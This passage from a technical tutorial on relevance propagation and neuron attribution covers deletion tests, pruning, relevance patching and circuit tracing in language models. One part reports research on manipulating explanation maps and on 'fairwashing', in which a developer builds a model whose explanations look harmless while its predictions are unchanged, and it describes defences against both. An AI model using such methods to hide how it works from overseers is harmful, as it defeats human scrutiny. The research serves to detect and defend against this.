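| x2 set to zero | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
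| x1 set to zero | 0 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Both set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

x2 has a relevance of −1, and removing it raises the output by 1. No neuron switches on or off, so the network still computes 4·x1 − x2 and the score is exactly right. x1 has a relevance of 8, which suggests that the output would fall from 7 to −1 without it. The output stays at 7 because two neurons depart from the linear formula. h1 stops at 0 instead of falling to −1, which adds 3, and h3 switches on, which adds 5.

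A deletion test extends this check to many inputs. It removes them in order of relevance, highest first, and tracks the output along the way. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. Samek and colleagues summarise the fall after L removals as

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) · Σₖ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾))

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals, k runs from 0 to L, and the result is averaged over all the images. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve".

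In the example network, removing x1 first gives falls of 0, 0 and 7, for an AOPC of 2.33. Removing x2 first gives 0, −1 and 7, for an AOPC of 2. The relevance order, which removes x1 first, has the higher AOPC even though the score of 8 badly overstates the effect of removing x1. A deletion test uses only the order of the scores, so a good result does not confirm their sizes.

Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three collections. In each image, they replaced 100 squares of 9 × 9 pixels, about 16% of the image, with random noise, and they repeated this ten times to reduce the effect of chance. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, and the epsilon rule did slightly better than the alpha-beta rule. Deconvolution, an older method that projects activations back to the pixels, came second. Sensitivity analysis did worst, and on one collection, SUN397, it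 did worse than replacing randomly chosen squares.

The main objection to deletion tests is that they create unnatural inputs. No photograph in the training data contains squares of coloured noise, so the output may fall because of the noise itself rather than the loss of the information it replaced. Samek and colleagues chose noise because they consider a region relevant if replacing it in *arbitrary* ways lowers the score. But every replacement has its own drawbacks. Bach and colleagues point out that a grey box may hide a flower but does little to hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

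The poor result on SUN397 suggests that the problem is real. Samek and colleagues used the same network on another collection, MIT Places, where sensitivity analysis did clearly better than chance, at least at first. They explain that the network was trained on data from MIT Places, and that the SUN397 images lie further from that data, in a region where the network's derivatives are less reliable. If the derivatives are less reliable for ordinary photographs from a different collection, they may well be less reliable for photographs with 100 squares of noise too.

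The example network has the same problem. Suppose x1 was never smaller than x2 in the training data. Then h3 was never active during training, and its large outgoing weight is an accident. The network does output 7 without x1, but such an input never occurs in practice.

Retraining on the selected inputs, as in the knot study, avoids unnatural inputs because the new network learns from the reduced data. It tests whether the selected inputs contain enough information for the task, but the original network might have relied on others. Deletion tests are still useful for comparing methods if each comparison uses the same replacements for every method, though a result is more convincing if it holds for several kinds of replacement.

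### Changing the map but not the prediction

Small changes to an input can also change the explanation without changing the output. In the earlier example network with x2 = 1, moving x1 from 1.01 to 0.99 reverses the signs of both scores under the basic rule, but the output stays at 3.04.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can even choose the new map. They took two random photographs, for example of a dog and a cat, and searched for a slight alteration of the dog picture that would give it the cat picture's map. The search minimises

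‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one, h the explanation, hᵗ the target map and g the network's output. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output where it was.

Researchers attacked six explanation methods on VGG-16 by altering images so that each method would produce a chosen target map. They used 100 images per method. For LRP, they combined the positive-only rule with the box rule for the pixels. For every method, the new maps closely resembled their targets, the alterations were hard to see, and the predicted class never changed. The attack also worked on three other networks. The positive-only rule hardly reacts to random noise, but this offers little protection against a deliberate search over thousands of steps.

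Dombrowski and colleagues trace the weakness to the sharp bends in a ReLU network's output, where the gradient changes direction abruptly. Their defence computes the explanation on a smoother copy of the network, in which each ReLU becomes a softplus function:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

A large β gives almost a ReLU, and lowering it makes the curve gentler. For the gradient method, the map provably changes by at most a constant times β for each unit of distance along a surface of equal output. For LRP, the evidence is experimental, and lowering β to around 1 restored the original maps. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but this is considerably harder.

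With β = 1, gradient times input in the example network gives scores of −0.03 and 2.89 at x1 = 1.01, and −0.07 and 2.92 at x1 = 0.99, so the scores no longer jump between the two points. But the smoothed network's output at x1 = 1.01 is 8.59 instead of 3.04, so these scores explain a noticeably different function. Almost all of the difference in output comes from h1 and h3, because their weighted sums are close to zero, where the softplus differs most from the ReLU.

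An attacker who controls the model can manipulate its explanations without changing the inputs. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) starts from the fact that real data fill only a small part of the input space. A theorem in the paper states that a function defined on that part can be extended to the whole space with any derivatives we like in the directions that lead away from the data. A developer could therefore train a model that makes the same predictions as the original on all realistic inputs but has harmless-looking explanations.

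For instance, suppose x1 is always twice x2 in the data for the example network. Adding −4·(x1 − 2·x2) to the output then changes no prediction, because the term in brackets is always zero. But near the usual input, the network now computes 7·x2 instead of 4·x1 − x2. Gradient times input changes from 8 to 0 for x1 and from −1 to 7 for x2, so x1 appears to play no part.

The theorem also suggests a defence, which is to keep only the part of the gradient that runs along the data. In the example, the data lie along the direction (2, 1). Projecting either network's gradient onto this direction gives (2.8, 1.4), and multiplying by the inputs gives both networks scores of 5.6 and 1.4, which still add to 7. With photographs, nobody knows exactly which directions run along the data, so the defence depends on how well we can estimate them.

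## Comparing hidden neurons

A heatmap of the inputs combines the contributions of all the hidden neurons. To see what each hidden neuron contributed, we can stop the backward pass at its layer and compare the relevance scores there. In the example network with x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, a single step back from the output gives h1 a relevance of 3, h2 a relevance of 4 and h3 a relevance of 0.

Researchers often score a whole convolutional filter by summing the relevances of all the neurons in its channel. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) scores filters this way for a network that takes genetic sequences as input and has one output for each cell type. Each backward pass starts from one of these outputs, so a filter gets a separate score for every cell type.

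### Why the propagation coefficient cannot rank neurons

In a ReLU network, we can change a neuron's propagation coefficient, its influence per unit of activation, without changing what the network computes. This is a reason to doubt that the coefficient is a purer measure of importance than relevance, which also depends on how active the neuron is.

Take a hidden neuron i with activation aᵢ and coefficient cᵢ. Multiply its incoming weights and bias by a positive number k, and divide its outgoing weights by k. This has four effects:

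1. The weighted sum is k times as large, and so is the activation, because ReLU(kz) = k · ReLU(z).
2. Each term that the neuron adds to a neuron j above it is (k·aᵢ) · (wᵢⱼ/k) = aᵢwᵢⱼ, as before. The output and all the later activations and coefficients therefore stay the same.
3. The coefficient, Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ/zⱼ) · cⱼ, falls to cᵢ/k because every outgoing weight is k times smaller.
4. The relevance is (k·aᵢ) · (cᵢ/k) = aᵢcᵢ, also as before.

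The table shows the result for h1 with k = 10.

| | h1 before | h1 after | h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Coefficient | 3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Relevance | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Neuron h1 drops from above h2 to below it when we rank the neurons by coefficient, and rises from below h2 to above it when we rank them by activation. Since k can be any positive number, we could give h1 any positive coefficient, so neither ranking reflects the function that the network computes.

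The argument is exact only for ReLU and similar functions, because rescaling the weights of a tanh or GELU neuron changes the output. The coefficient is still a poor basis for ranking tanh or GELU neurons, since a change of one unit may be tiny for one neuron but larger than any change that occurs in another.

The epsilon rule is a partial exception to the fourth step. Rescaling doesn't change h1's own relevance, but it changes how much of that relevance h1 passes on. With ε = 1, h1 passes on half of its relevance before the rescaling and ten elevenths after it, so the inputs' scores change.

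### Averages over a dataset

A general ranking of neurons has to pool many predictions. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, use the simplest method, which is to average the signed relevance over n reference inputs:

R̄ₖ = (1/n) · Σᵢ Rₖ(xᵢ)

We could also average the absolute values, or set negative scores to zero before averaging. Here are four imaginary neurons, each with its relevance on four inputs.

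| Neuron | Relevance on each input | Signed average | Absolute average | Positive-only average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, −4, 4, −4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | −3, −3, −3, −3 | −3 | 3 | 0 |

The signed average makes A look irrelevant, although A has a large effect on every input. The absolute average ranks A and D highest but doesn't show that D always opposes the output. The positive-only average is zero for D and the same for A and B. None of the three averages separates B, which always helps a little, from C, which helps a lot on one input in four. Telling them apart requires the full set of scores or separate averages for each class.

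How much the signs matter depends on the network and on where the pass starts. In the example network, a hidden neuron's relevance for y never changes sign, because its activation is never negative and its outgoing weight is fixed. Signs vary more in lower layers and when each pass starts from whichever class the network predicted.

The starting value also affects the average. If both input values to the example network double, the output doubles to 14 and so do all the relevances, so that example counts twice as much in the average. Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) avoid this in *Pruning by Explaining* by starting every pass with a relevance of 1 instead of the logit, so that each reference image counts equally, however confident the network is.

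### Neurons in different layers

Relevance is conserved, so it adds up to the same total in every layer. Xiong and colleagues consider this the basis for comparing scores across layers. But as with SynFlow's scores, equal totals mean lower averages in wider layers. A total of 7 averages 0.7 over 10 neurons but 0.007 over 1,000, so a single ranking of both layers tends to put the wider layer's neurons at the bottom, even if both layers are equally necessary to the network.

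The same effect can occur within a layer. Suppose we replace h2 with two copies, each with half of its outgoing weight. The output doesn't change, but each copy has a relevance of 2, so h1 now ranks first with 3. These scores are correct, since removing one copy lowers the output by 2. They measure each neuron's share of the output, which is smaller when several neurons compute the same thing.

Layers with equal total relevance can also contain different amounts of positive and negative relevance. In the example, the absolute scores add up to 7 in the hidden layer and 9 at the inputs. A ranking by absolute value would therefore favour layers with more cancellation. The positive-only rule avoids this when the output is positive, because all its scores are then non-negative.

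A cautious alternative is to compare neurons only within their own layer. *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022), which uses an attribution method other than LRP, ranks neurons within each layer and removes the same fraction from each. This keeps wide layers from being pruned more heavily than others, but it assumes every layer has the same proportion of dispensable neurons.

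### What a neuron responded to

A high relevance score shows that a neuron is important but not what it detected. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced concept relevance propagation, which continues the backward pass from the chosen neuron or channel alone to produce a heatmap of the inputs it used.

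In the example network, x2's relevance of −1 is the sum of −3 through h1 and 2 through h2. An ordinary heatmap shows only this sum, so x2 looks nearly irrelevant.

For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap mostly highlighted the bird's head. The separate maps showed one channel responding to a red spot on the head, another to the black eye, and two to the dots on the body. The dotted texture was the most relevant feature. Names such as "red spot" are the researchers' interpretations, based on example images for each channel.

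The usual way to find such examples is to search a dataset for the images that activate a channel most. Achtibat and colleagues instead choose the images on which the channel has the highest relevance. In the example network, the two methods would choose the same images for a hidden neuron, because its relevance for y is always its activation times the same weight. For neurons further from the output, the coefficient that multiplies the activation changes from one input to the next, as we can see by treating x1 as the neuron of interest.

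| Input (x1, x2) | Value of x1 | Coefficient of x1 | Relevance of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| (3, 4) | 3 | −4 | −12 |

The second input has the higher value of x1, but there x1 counts against the output. A search by relevance would choose the first.

One case involved a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it. The most activating images suggested that the relevant filters in VGG-16 detected white strokes, while the most relevant images suggested that the network used them for written characters. The researchers zeroed up to 20 of these filters and found that the filters helped the prediction but were not needed to recognise the safe. One of the filters was also highly relevant for whistles, mops and can openers, whose photographs had similar watermarks. But the network used the same filter for a puma's whiskers and for spiderwebs, so deleting it would remove legitimate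 evidence as well as the watermark shortcut.

Relevance can also separate neurons whose activations look alike. Four filters in a later layer of VGG-16 all responded to buttons and keys. For the class "remote control", the two filters for round buttons had positive relevance and the one for laptop keys had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth filter had little relevance for either class but was highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". Merging the four because their activations were similar would have lost these distinctions.

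In a user study, Achtibat and colleagues trained one classifier to rely on a black border around the image and another not to. They then asked 25 participants per explanation method whether the border had affected a prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
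| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. Participants who saw integrated gradients did worst but were the most confident, while those who saw the concept explanations rated them the least clear. The other methods provided a heatmap without examples, so the study supports the concept explanations as a whole but does not show whether choosing examples by relevance is better than choosing them by activation.

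### Conductance

LRP computes a hidden neuron's contribution from a single state of the network. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, instead add up its influence while the input changes gradually from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x. They call the result the neuron's conductance:

Cond(h) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) · (∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

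Here F is the output, h is the hidden neuron, and the derivatives are evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′). At each small step, the formula multiplies the change in h by the slope of the output with respect to h. By the chain rule, the conductances in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′), so conductance is conserved like relevance.

With a baseline of zero, the hidden neurons of the example network have conductances of 3, 4 and 0, the same as their relevances. The two measures agree for any ReLU network without biases, because scaling the whole input up from zero switches no neuron on or off. With a baseline of x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, where the output is 3, the conductances are instead 3 for h1 and 1 for h2, which reverses their order.

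The methods differ when the slope changes along the way from the baseline. Dhamdhere and colleagues use several small examples to show that activation times gradient can have the wrong size or sign. Two of these examples need correction. The saturation example uses max(h, 1), but its description fits min(h, 1). The example of a score that is too large puts the neuron just below a threshold, but the gradient there is zero, and the score is too large only just above the threshold. They mention that extending this example can produce a wrong sign, as in the last row of this table. The baseline is zero in every row.

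| Output | h | Value of the output | Activation times gradient | LRP, basic rule | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(h, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(h − 1) | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 3·ReLU(h − 1) − h | 1.1 | −0.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 | −0.8 |

In the first row, LRP's score depends on how the program computes the minimum. If the minimum is an activation function, all the relevance passes to h. If the program computes it as 1 − ReLU(1 − h), the ReLU outputs 0 and the relevance stays with the constant 1.

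The other two errors do apply to LRP when the denominator includes the bias. The bias of −1 receives a relevance of −1 in the second row and −3 in the third, so h receives too much. Leaving out the bias would give h the right score in both rows. This doesn't justify leaving it out in general, because h is the only hidden neuron here, and any method that assigns the whole output to the layer would score it correctly.

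In another example, the network computes −x. At x = 1, the neuron's value is −1 and the slope of the output with respect to it is 1. A score that averages slopes without multiplying by the change in activation is therefore positive, although the output is negative. The propagation coefficient is also positive, but the LRP relevance is −1, as it should be.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also tested the scores by removing filters from an image classifier. For each of 100 images, they removed the ten filters with the highest conductance one at a time and recorded the fall in the logit. This fall had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance, 0.92 with activation times gradient and 0.07 with activation alone. They attribute the 0.92 to the design of the test, since removing one filter is much like measuring a gradient. But many users want to predict the effect of removing a filter, and removing one out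 of 5,484 probably switches few later neurons on or off. In a ReLU network, the basic rule with biases in the denominator equals activation times gradient, so this result also supports that rule.

Conductance did better at finding filters for a whole class. On four tasks with five classes each, a simple classifier that used only the five filters with the highest pooled scores averaged 69% accuracy with conductance and 57% with activation times gradient. With 20 filters, the averages were 88% and 84%. This test measures how much information about the class the filters contain, not how much the original network relies on them.

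### Choosing one neuron in every layer

Scoring neurons one at a time can miss those that work together across layers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, noticed a related problem in two image models of almost identical design. When they scored neurons individually, the two models' most influential neurons were in nearly opposite layers. They therefore looked for a set with one neuron from each layer, scored by

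J = (Σₙ aₙ) · ∫₀¹ Σₗ ∂F(αa₁, …, αa_N)/∂aₗ dα

where a₁ to a_N are the activations of the chosen neurons and F is the probability of the image's correct label. The formula raises all the chosen activations together from zero to their actual values. The search begins in the first layer, tries every neuron and keeps the best, then does the same in the next layer with the earlier choices fixed. It can miss the best set, because a neuron that looks weak at first may matter more in combination with later ones.

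The score J multiplies every activation by every slope, including those of other neurons, so it is not a sum of path products and doesn't divide the output among the neurons. Suppose two neurons have activations of 1 and 4 and constant slopes of 3 and 1. Multiplying each activation by its own slope gives a total of 7, but J is (1 + 4) · (3 + 1) = 20. If we multiply the first neuron's activation by 10 and divide its slope by 10, J becomes (10 + 4) · (0.3 + 1) = 18.2, so it lacks the invariance to rescaling that relevance has in a ReLU network.

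The sets nevertheless do well in removal tests. The table shows the change in accuracy after setting the chosen neurons to zero. "Influence pattern" is an earlier method that also selects one neuron per layer.

| Model | Highest activation | Influence pattern | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 0.07% | −0.50% | −2.40% |
| ViT-B-32 | −0.15% | −1.24% | −3.81% |
| ViT-L-32 | 0.16% | −1.41% | −5.28% |
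| MAE-B-16 | −2.80% | −15.67% | −26.50% |

Doubling the chosen activations instead raised accuracy by between 2% and 7%. This improvement is not usable because the search needs the correct label to choose the neurons.

Wang and colleagues pooled the results by counting how often each neuron was chosen for images of the same class. Similar classes had similar counts. Counting prevents a few extreme scores from dominating, but a neuron that narrowly comes second on every image gets a count of zero.

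### Attention heads in translation

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) used LRP to compare attention heads in models that translate from English. The encoder, which reads the English sentence, had 48 heads. They computed each head's contribution to the highest logit and found that a few heads in every layer had far more relevance than the others.

Many of the top heads performed recognisable functions, such as attending to the next word or linking a verb to its object. Relevance mostly agreed with a simpler measure, how strongly a head concentrates its attention on one token. The main exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, whose attention was spread out. It tended to attend to rare words. In the model trained on film subtitles, it pointed to the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that contained a word outside the 500 most common.

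The paper is well known for removing most of the heads. Voita and colleagues chose which ones without using LRP, by multiplying each head's output by a gate and continuing to train the encoder with a penalty on the number of open gates. Only ten of the 48 heads were needed to stay within 0.15 points of the full model on BLEU, a score for translation quality. On the subtitles, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points.

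The two methods support each other indirectly, because heads with recognisable functions tended to rank high by relevance and to be removed last. But the encoder could adapt during the extra training, so the remaining heads may have taken over functions from the removed ones. A direct test of the LRP ranking would remove heads in order of relevance without changing the remaining weights.

### Pruning by relevance

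Yeom and colleagues did use LRP to decide which filters to remove. They computed relevance with the positive-only rule, added it up for each filter, ranked the filters of all layers together and removed the lowest 5%. They then repeated the process with new scores. The repetition matters because removing filters changes the relevance of those that remain, as *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* (2025) points out.

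The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 on three datasets with retraining after each round. The Taylor criterion uses gradients to estimate how much removing a filter would change the training loss.

| Dataset, filters removed | Unpruned | LRP | Taylor | Weight size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene 15, 55% | 88.3% | 85.4% | 80.3% | 80.2% |
| Event 8, 55% | 96.2% | 94.2% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| Cats and dogs, 60% | 98.4% | 98.0% | 96.3% | 97.0% |

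These networks have lost the same number of filters but differ in size. On Scene 15, the LRP version kept 13.7 million parameters and needed 3.0 billion operations per image, compared with 12.1 million and 2.45 billion for the Taylor version. Some of LRP's advantage may come from keeping a larger network.

LRP's advantage was greater without retraining. Using only ten images from each of three classes, LRP kept accuracy up to 52 percentage points higher than the Taylor criterion did on ResNet-50, and up to 10 points higher on VGG-16. The scores from the positive-only rule change little from one image to the next, so a few reference images can be enough for a stable ranking.

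A network with many spare neurons can lose very different sets of them and still work, so successful pruning does not prove that a ranking has found *the* important neurons. Yeom and colleagues found that in small networks with 3,000 hidden neurons, pruning by relevance and pruning by weight size both preserved the boundaries between classes well. Yet on one dataset, the two methods shared almost none of the first 250 neurons they would remove.

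Hatefi and colleagues extended the approach to language models by removing individual weights from Llama and OPT models. They report that this can make the models substantially smaller with little loss of performance. The scores identify weights that are seldom needed if the reference texts are varied, or the weights for a particular task if the texts are all examples of that task.

They also used the scores to remove unwanted behaviour, such as toxic answers. For each weight, they subtracted its average relevance on toxic examples from its average relevance on general text, then removed the weights with the lowest differences. But the difference doesn't show how large either score is. A weight that scores 5 on general text and 9 on toxic text has the same difference, −4, as one that scores 0 and 4, although removing the first probably does more damage to ordinary answers.

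Signed averages cause a similar problem for compression. Removing weights in ascending order of signed average starts with the most negative ones, as with neuron D in the earlier table, even though these weights influence the explained output by consistently lowering it. The positive-only rule has a related problem, because it gives zero relevance to any neuron whose outgoing weights are all negative.

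Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are harder to prune with attribution scores. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that scores based on the answer token saturate in every such model tested. Pruning by these scores destroyed accuracy on reasoning tasks but barely changed the models' prediction of ordinary text. This is probably because the answer is nearly certain once the reasoning is written, so the answer token gives little information about which neurons produced the reasoning. The effects of removing single neurons also cancelled each other out, and importance could be located only in groups of about 100 neurons or more, so a ranking of individual neurons in these models may be finer than the measured effects justify.

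## Tracing influence through language models

The direct way to measure a neuron's effect on a prediction is to change its activation and run the model again. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, has about 459,000 neurons, so testing each one on a single prompt would take about that many runs. Researchers who trace a behaviour through such a model therefore estimate most of these effects from a backward pass and directly measure only a few promising parts.

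### Relevance patching

These methods usually estimate the effect of activation patching, which takes two prompts that differ in one respect, replaces an activation in the run on the original prompt with its value from the run on the other, and measures how the output changes. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used sentences such as "After John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". The other prompt swaps the two people's roles, so its answer is "John". They measured the output as the logit of one name minus the logit of the other.

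A cheaper method, Neel Nanda's attribution patching, multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with the propagation coefficient from LRP:

score(n) = (a′ₙ − aₙ) · cₙ

Here aₙ is the activation on the original prompt, a′ₙ is its value on the other prompt, and cₙ is the propagation coefficient on the original prompt. If the component outputs several numbers, the score is the sum of the products for each number. Both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components they score. When a′ₙ is zero, the score is the relevance with its sign reversed.

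The example network outputs 7 on the original input, where x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, and 10 on the other input, where x1 = 1 and x2 = 2.

| Part | Original value | Other value | Coefficient | Estimated change in output | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| x2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| h1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| h2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

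All five estimates are exact. Neuron h3 has zero relevance because it is inactive on the original input, but it has the highest score because it is active on the other. Each score still describes a single patch. The scores of the two inputs add up to −5, but patching both together raises the output by 3.

The example network has only ReLUs, so the coefficients equal the gradients and attribution patching would give the same scores as relevance patching. In GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models, the methods differ only in that relevance patching holds the divisor in each normalisation layer constant and uses the ratio f(z)/z instead of the slope of each activation function. For Qwen2 and Gemma 2, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues added the half rule for gates. They used no special rule for attention.

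In the earlier normalisation example, the vector (1, 7) has a root mean square of 5, and the output is 10 times the first normalised number plus 5 times the second, which is 9. If a patch replaces the vector with (7, 1), the output rises by 6. Holding the divisor at 5 also gives an estimate of 6, because the new vector has the same root mean square, while the gradient gives 12.5. Prompts that contain the same words in different roles probably produce vectors of similar size, so the rule of holding the divisor constant should work well for patches between them. It loses this advantage when the size changes. Replacing (1, 7) with (7, 7) also raises the output by 6, but the constant divisor gives an estimate of 12 and the gradient gives 10.9.

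Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and relevance patching with activation patching on 100 prompt pairs and eight models. They scored the residual stream and the outputs of attention layers and MLP blocks (the layers of neurons between attention layers). The table shows how well each method's scores correlate with the effects measured by activation patching, with attribution patching first.

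| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
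| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of only 0.006 with the measured effects, while relevance patching had a correlation of 0.956. The gains on attention outputs were mostly small because the gradient already did well there, and on GPT-2 Small relevance patching did slightly worse. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, relevance patching helped on all three kinds of component, but no correlation exceeded 0.63.

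These results come from one task with three sentence templates. The researchers also summed the scores over each component's dimensions before comparing them, so the high correlations do not show that the method ranks individual neurons correctly.

### Circuits of single neurons

To test a ranking of smaller parts, researchers keep the highest-scoring ones as a circuit and replace the activations of everything else with averages. They then measure how much of the behaviour survives:

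faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the output of interest, such as a logit difference. Its value is m(C) when only the circuit C is intact, m(M) for the whole model, and m(∅) when averages replace everything. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1. The same formula applied to the rest of the model gives the completeness score, which should be 0 because a complete circuit leaves nothing useful outside it. In the example network, with zeros in place of averages, a circuit containing only h2 has a faithfulness of 4/7 and a completeness score of 3/7.

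Many researchers build circuits from learned features instead of neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations in terms of many features, only a few of which are active at once. In a second experiment, on verb agreement in Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 SAE features accounted for most of the model's performance, while roughly 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. The feature circuits they found with relevance patching were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps.

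Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that comparisons of this kind have put neurons at an unfair disadvantage. An MLP block computes the activations of its hidden neurons, multiplies them by output weights and adds the resulting vector to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of that output vector as "neurons". Arora and colleagues used the hidden activations instead, and the circuits shrank by a factor of about 100. They suggest this is because the activation function acts on each hidden neuron separately, which encourages the model to give individual neurons distinct roles, whereas no such function acts on the entries of the output vector.

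Their test used Llama 3.1 8B and four sentence templates in which the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", not "has". They found circuits on 300 pairs of prompts for each template and tested them on 40 others. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Relevance patching closed that gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. It needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. The count includes a neuron once for each position in the sentence where it appears, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower.

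Relevance patching helped only slightly with SAE features of MLP outputs and not at all with those of the residual stream. Its advantage on neurons, however, carried over to a setting without paired prompts, where zero replaces the activation from the other prompt and the score is ordinary relevance. This setting matters in practice because most real text has no natural counterpart that differs in only one respect.

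Arora and colleagues also scored the connections between neurons. Their score for the edge from neuron s to a later neuron t is

flow(s → t) = Rₜ · aₛwₛₜ / aₜ

where wₛₜ is the derivative of t's activation with respect to s under the LRP rules. This has the same form as an LRP message, namely the part of t's relevance that goes to s. The derivative can cover either every route from s to t or only those that avoid other MLP neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers kept the strongest edges and removed the others. With direct routes only, about 100,000 edges reached a faithfulness of more than 80%, better than either integrated gradients or the version with all routes. A likely reason is that the version with all routes counts some paths more than once, because the edges through intermediate neurons are also in the graph. Even so, nobody can read a graph of 100,000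 edges in the way they might read a list of 200 neurons.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues tested whether such circuits make sense using questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Answering this requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They computed relevance for the sum of the five highest logits and found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of that sum. They picked 23 of these whose automatically written descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". An earlier study of a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had found the same six categories among learned features.

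They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4 and ran the model again. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for example, the model still named a state capital, but the wrong one. A single neuron from the "say a capital" group had a consistent effect across the dataset's 50 questions. Varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of them.

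The single neuron is stronger evidence than the six groups because the researchers tested it on many questions and with moderate changes. The groups come from one prompt. The researchers selected their neurons by hand and chose a separate factor for each group, so it is less surprising that the groups look familiar and mostly behave as their names suggest.

### Attribution graphs

The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku used attribution graphs, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in detail in *Circuit Tracing*. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLP blocks using features that are rarely active. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features. When it replaced the MLP blocks,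 the model's most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts.

This is too inaccurate for studying a particular prediction, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected copy of the model for each prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back as constants and hold the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The copy gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt. Its only remaining non-linear steps are the features' activation functions, so it works like a very large version of the example network.

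The nodes of the graph are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the output logits. The edge from node s to node t has the weight

edge(s → t) = aₛ · wₛₜ

where wₛₜ adds up every route from s to t that passes through no other feature. Such a route can run straight along the residual stream or through attention heads. The edges entering a feature add up to its weighted sum, so they correspond to the terms aᵢwᵢⱼ that LRP uses to divide relevance. In the example network on its usual input, the edges into h1 are 2 and −1, those into h2 are 2 and 2, and those into the output are 3 and 4.

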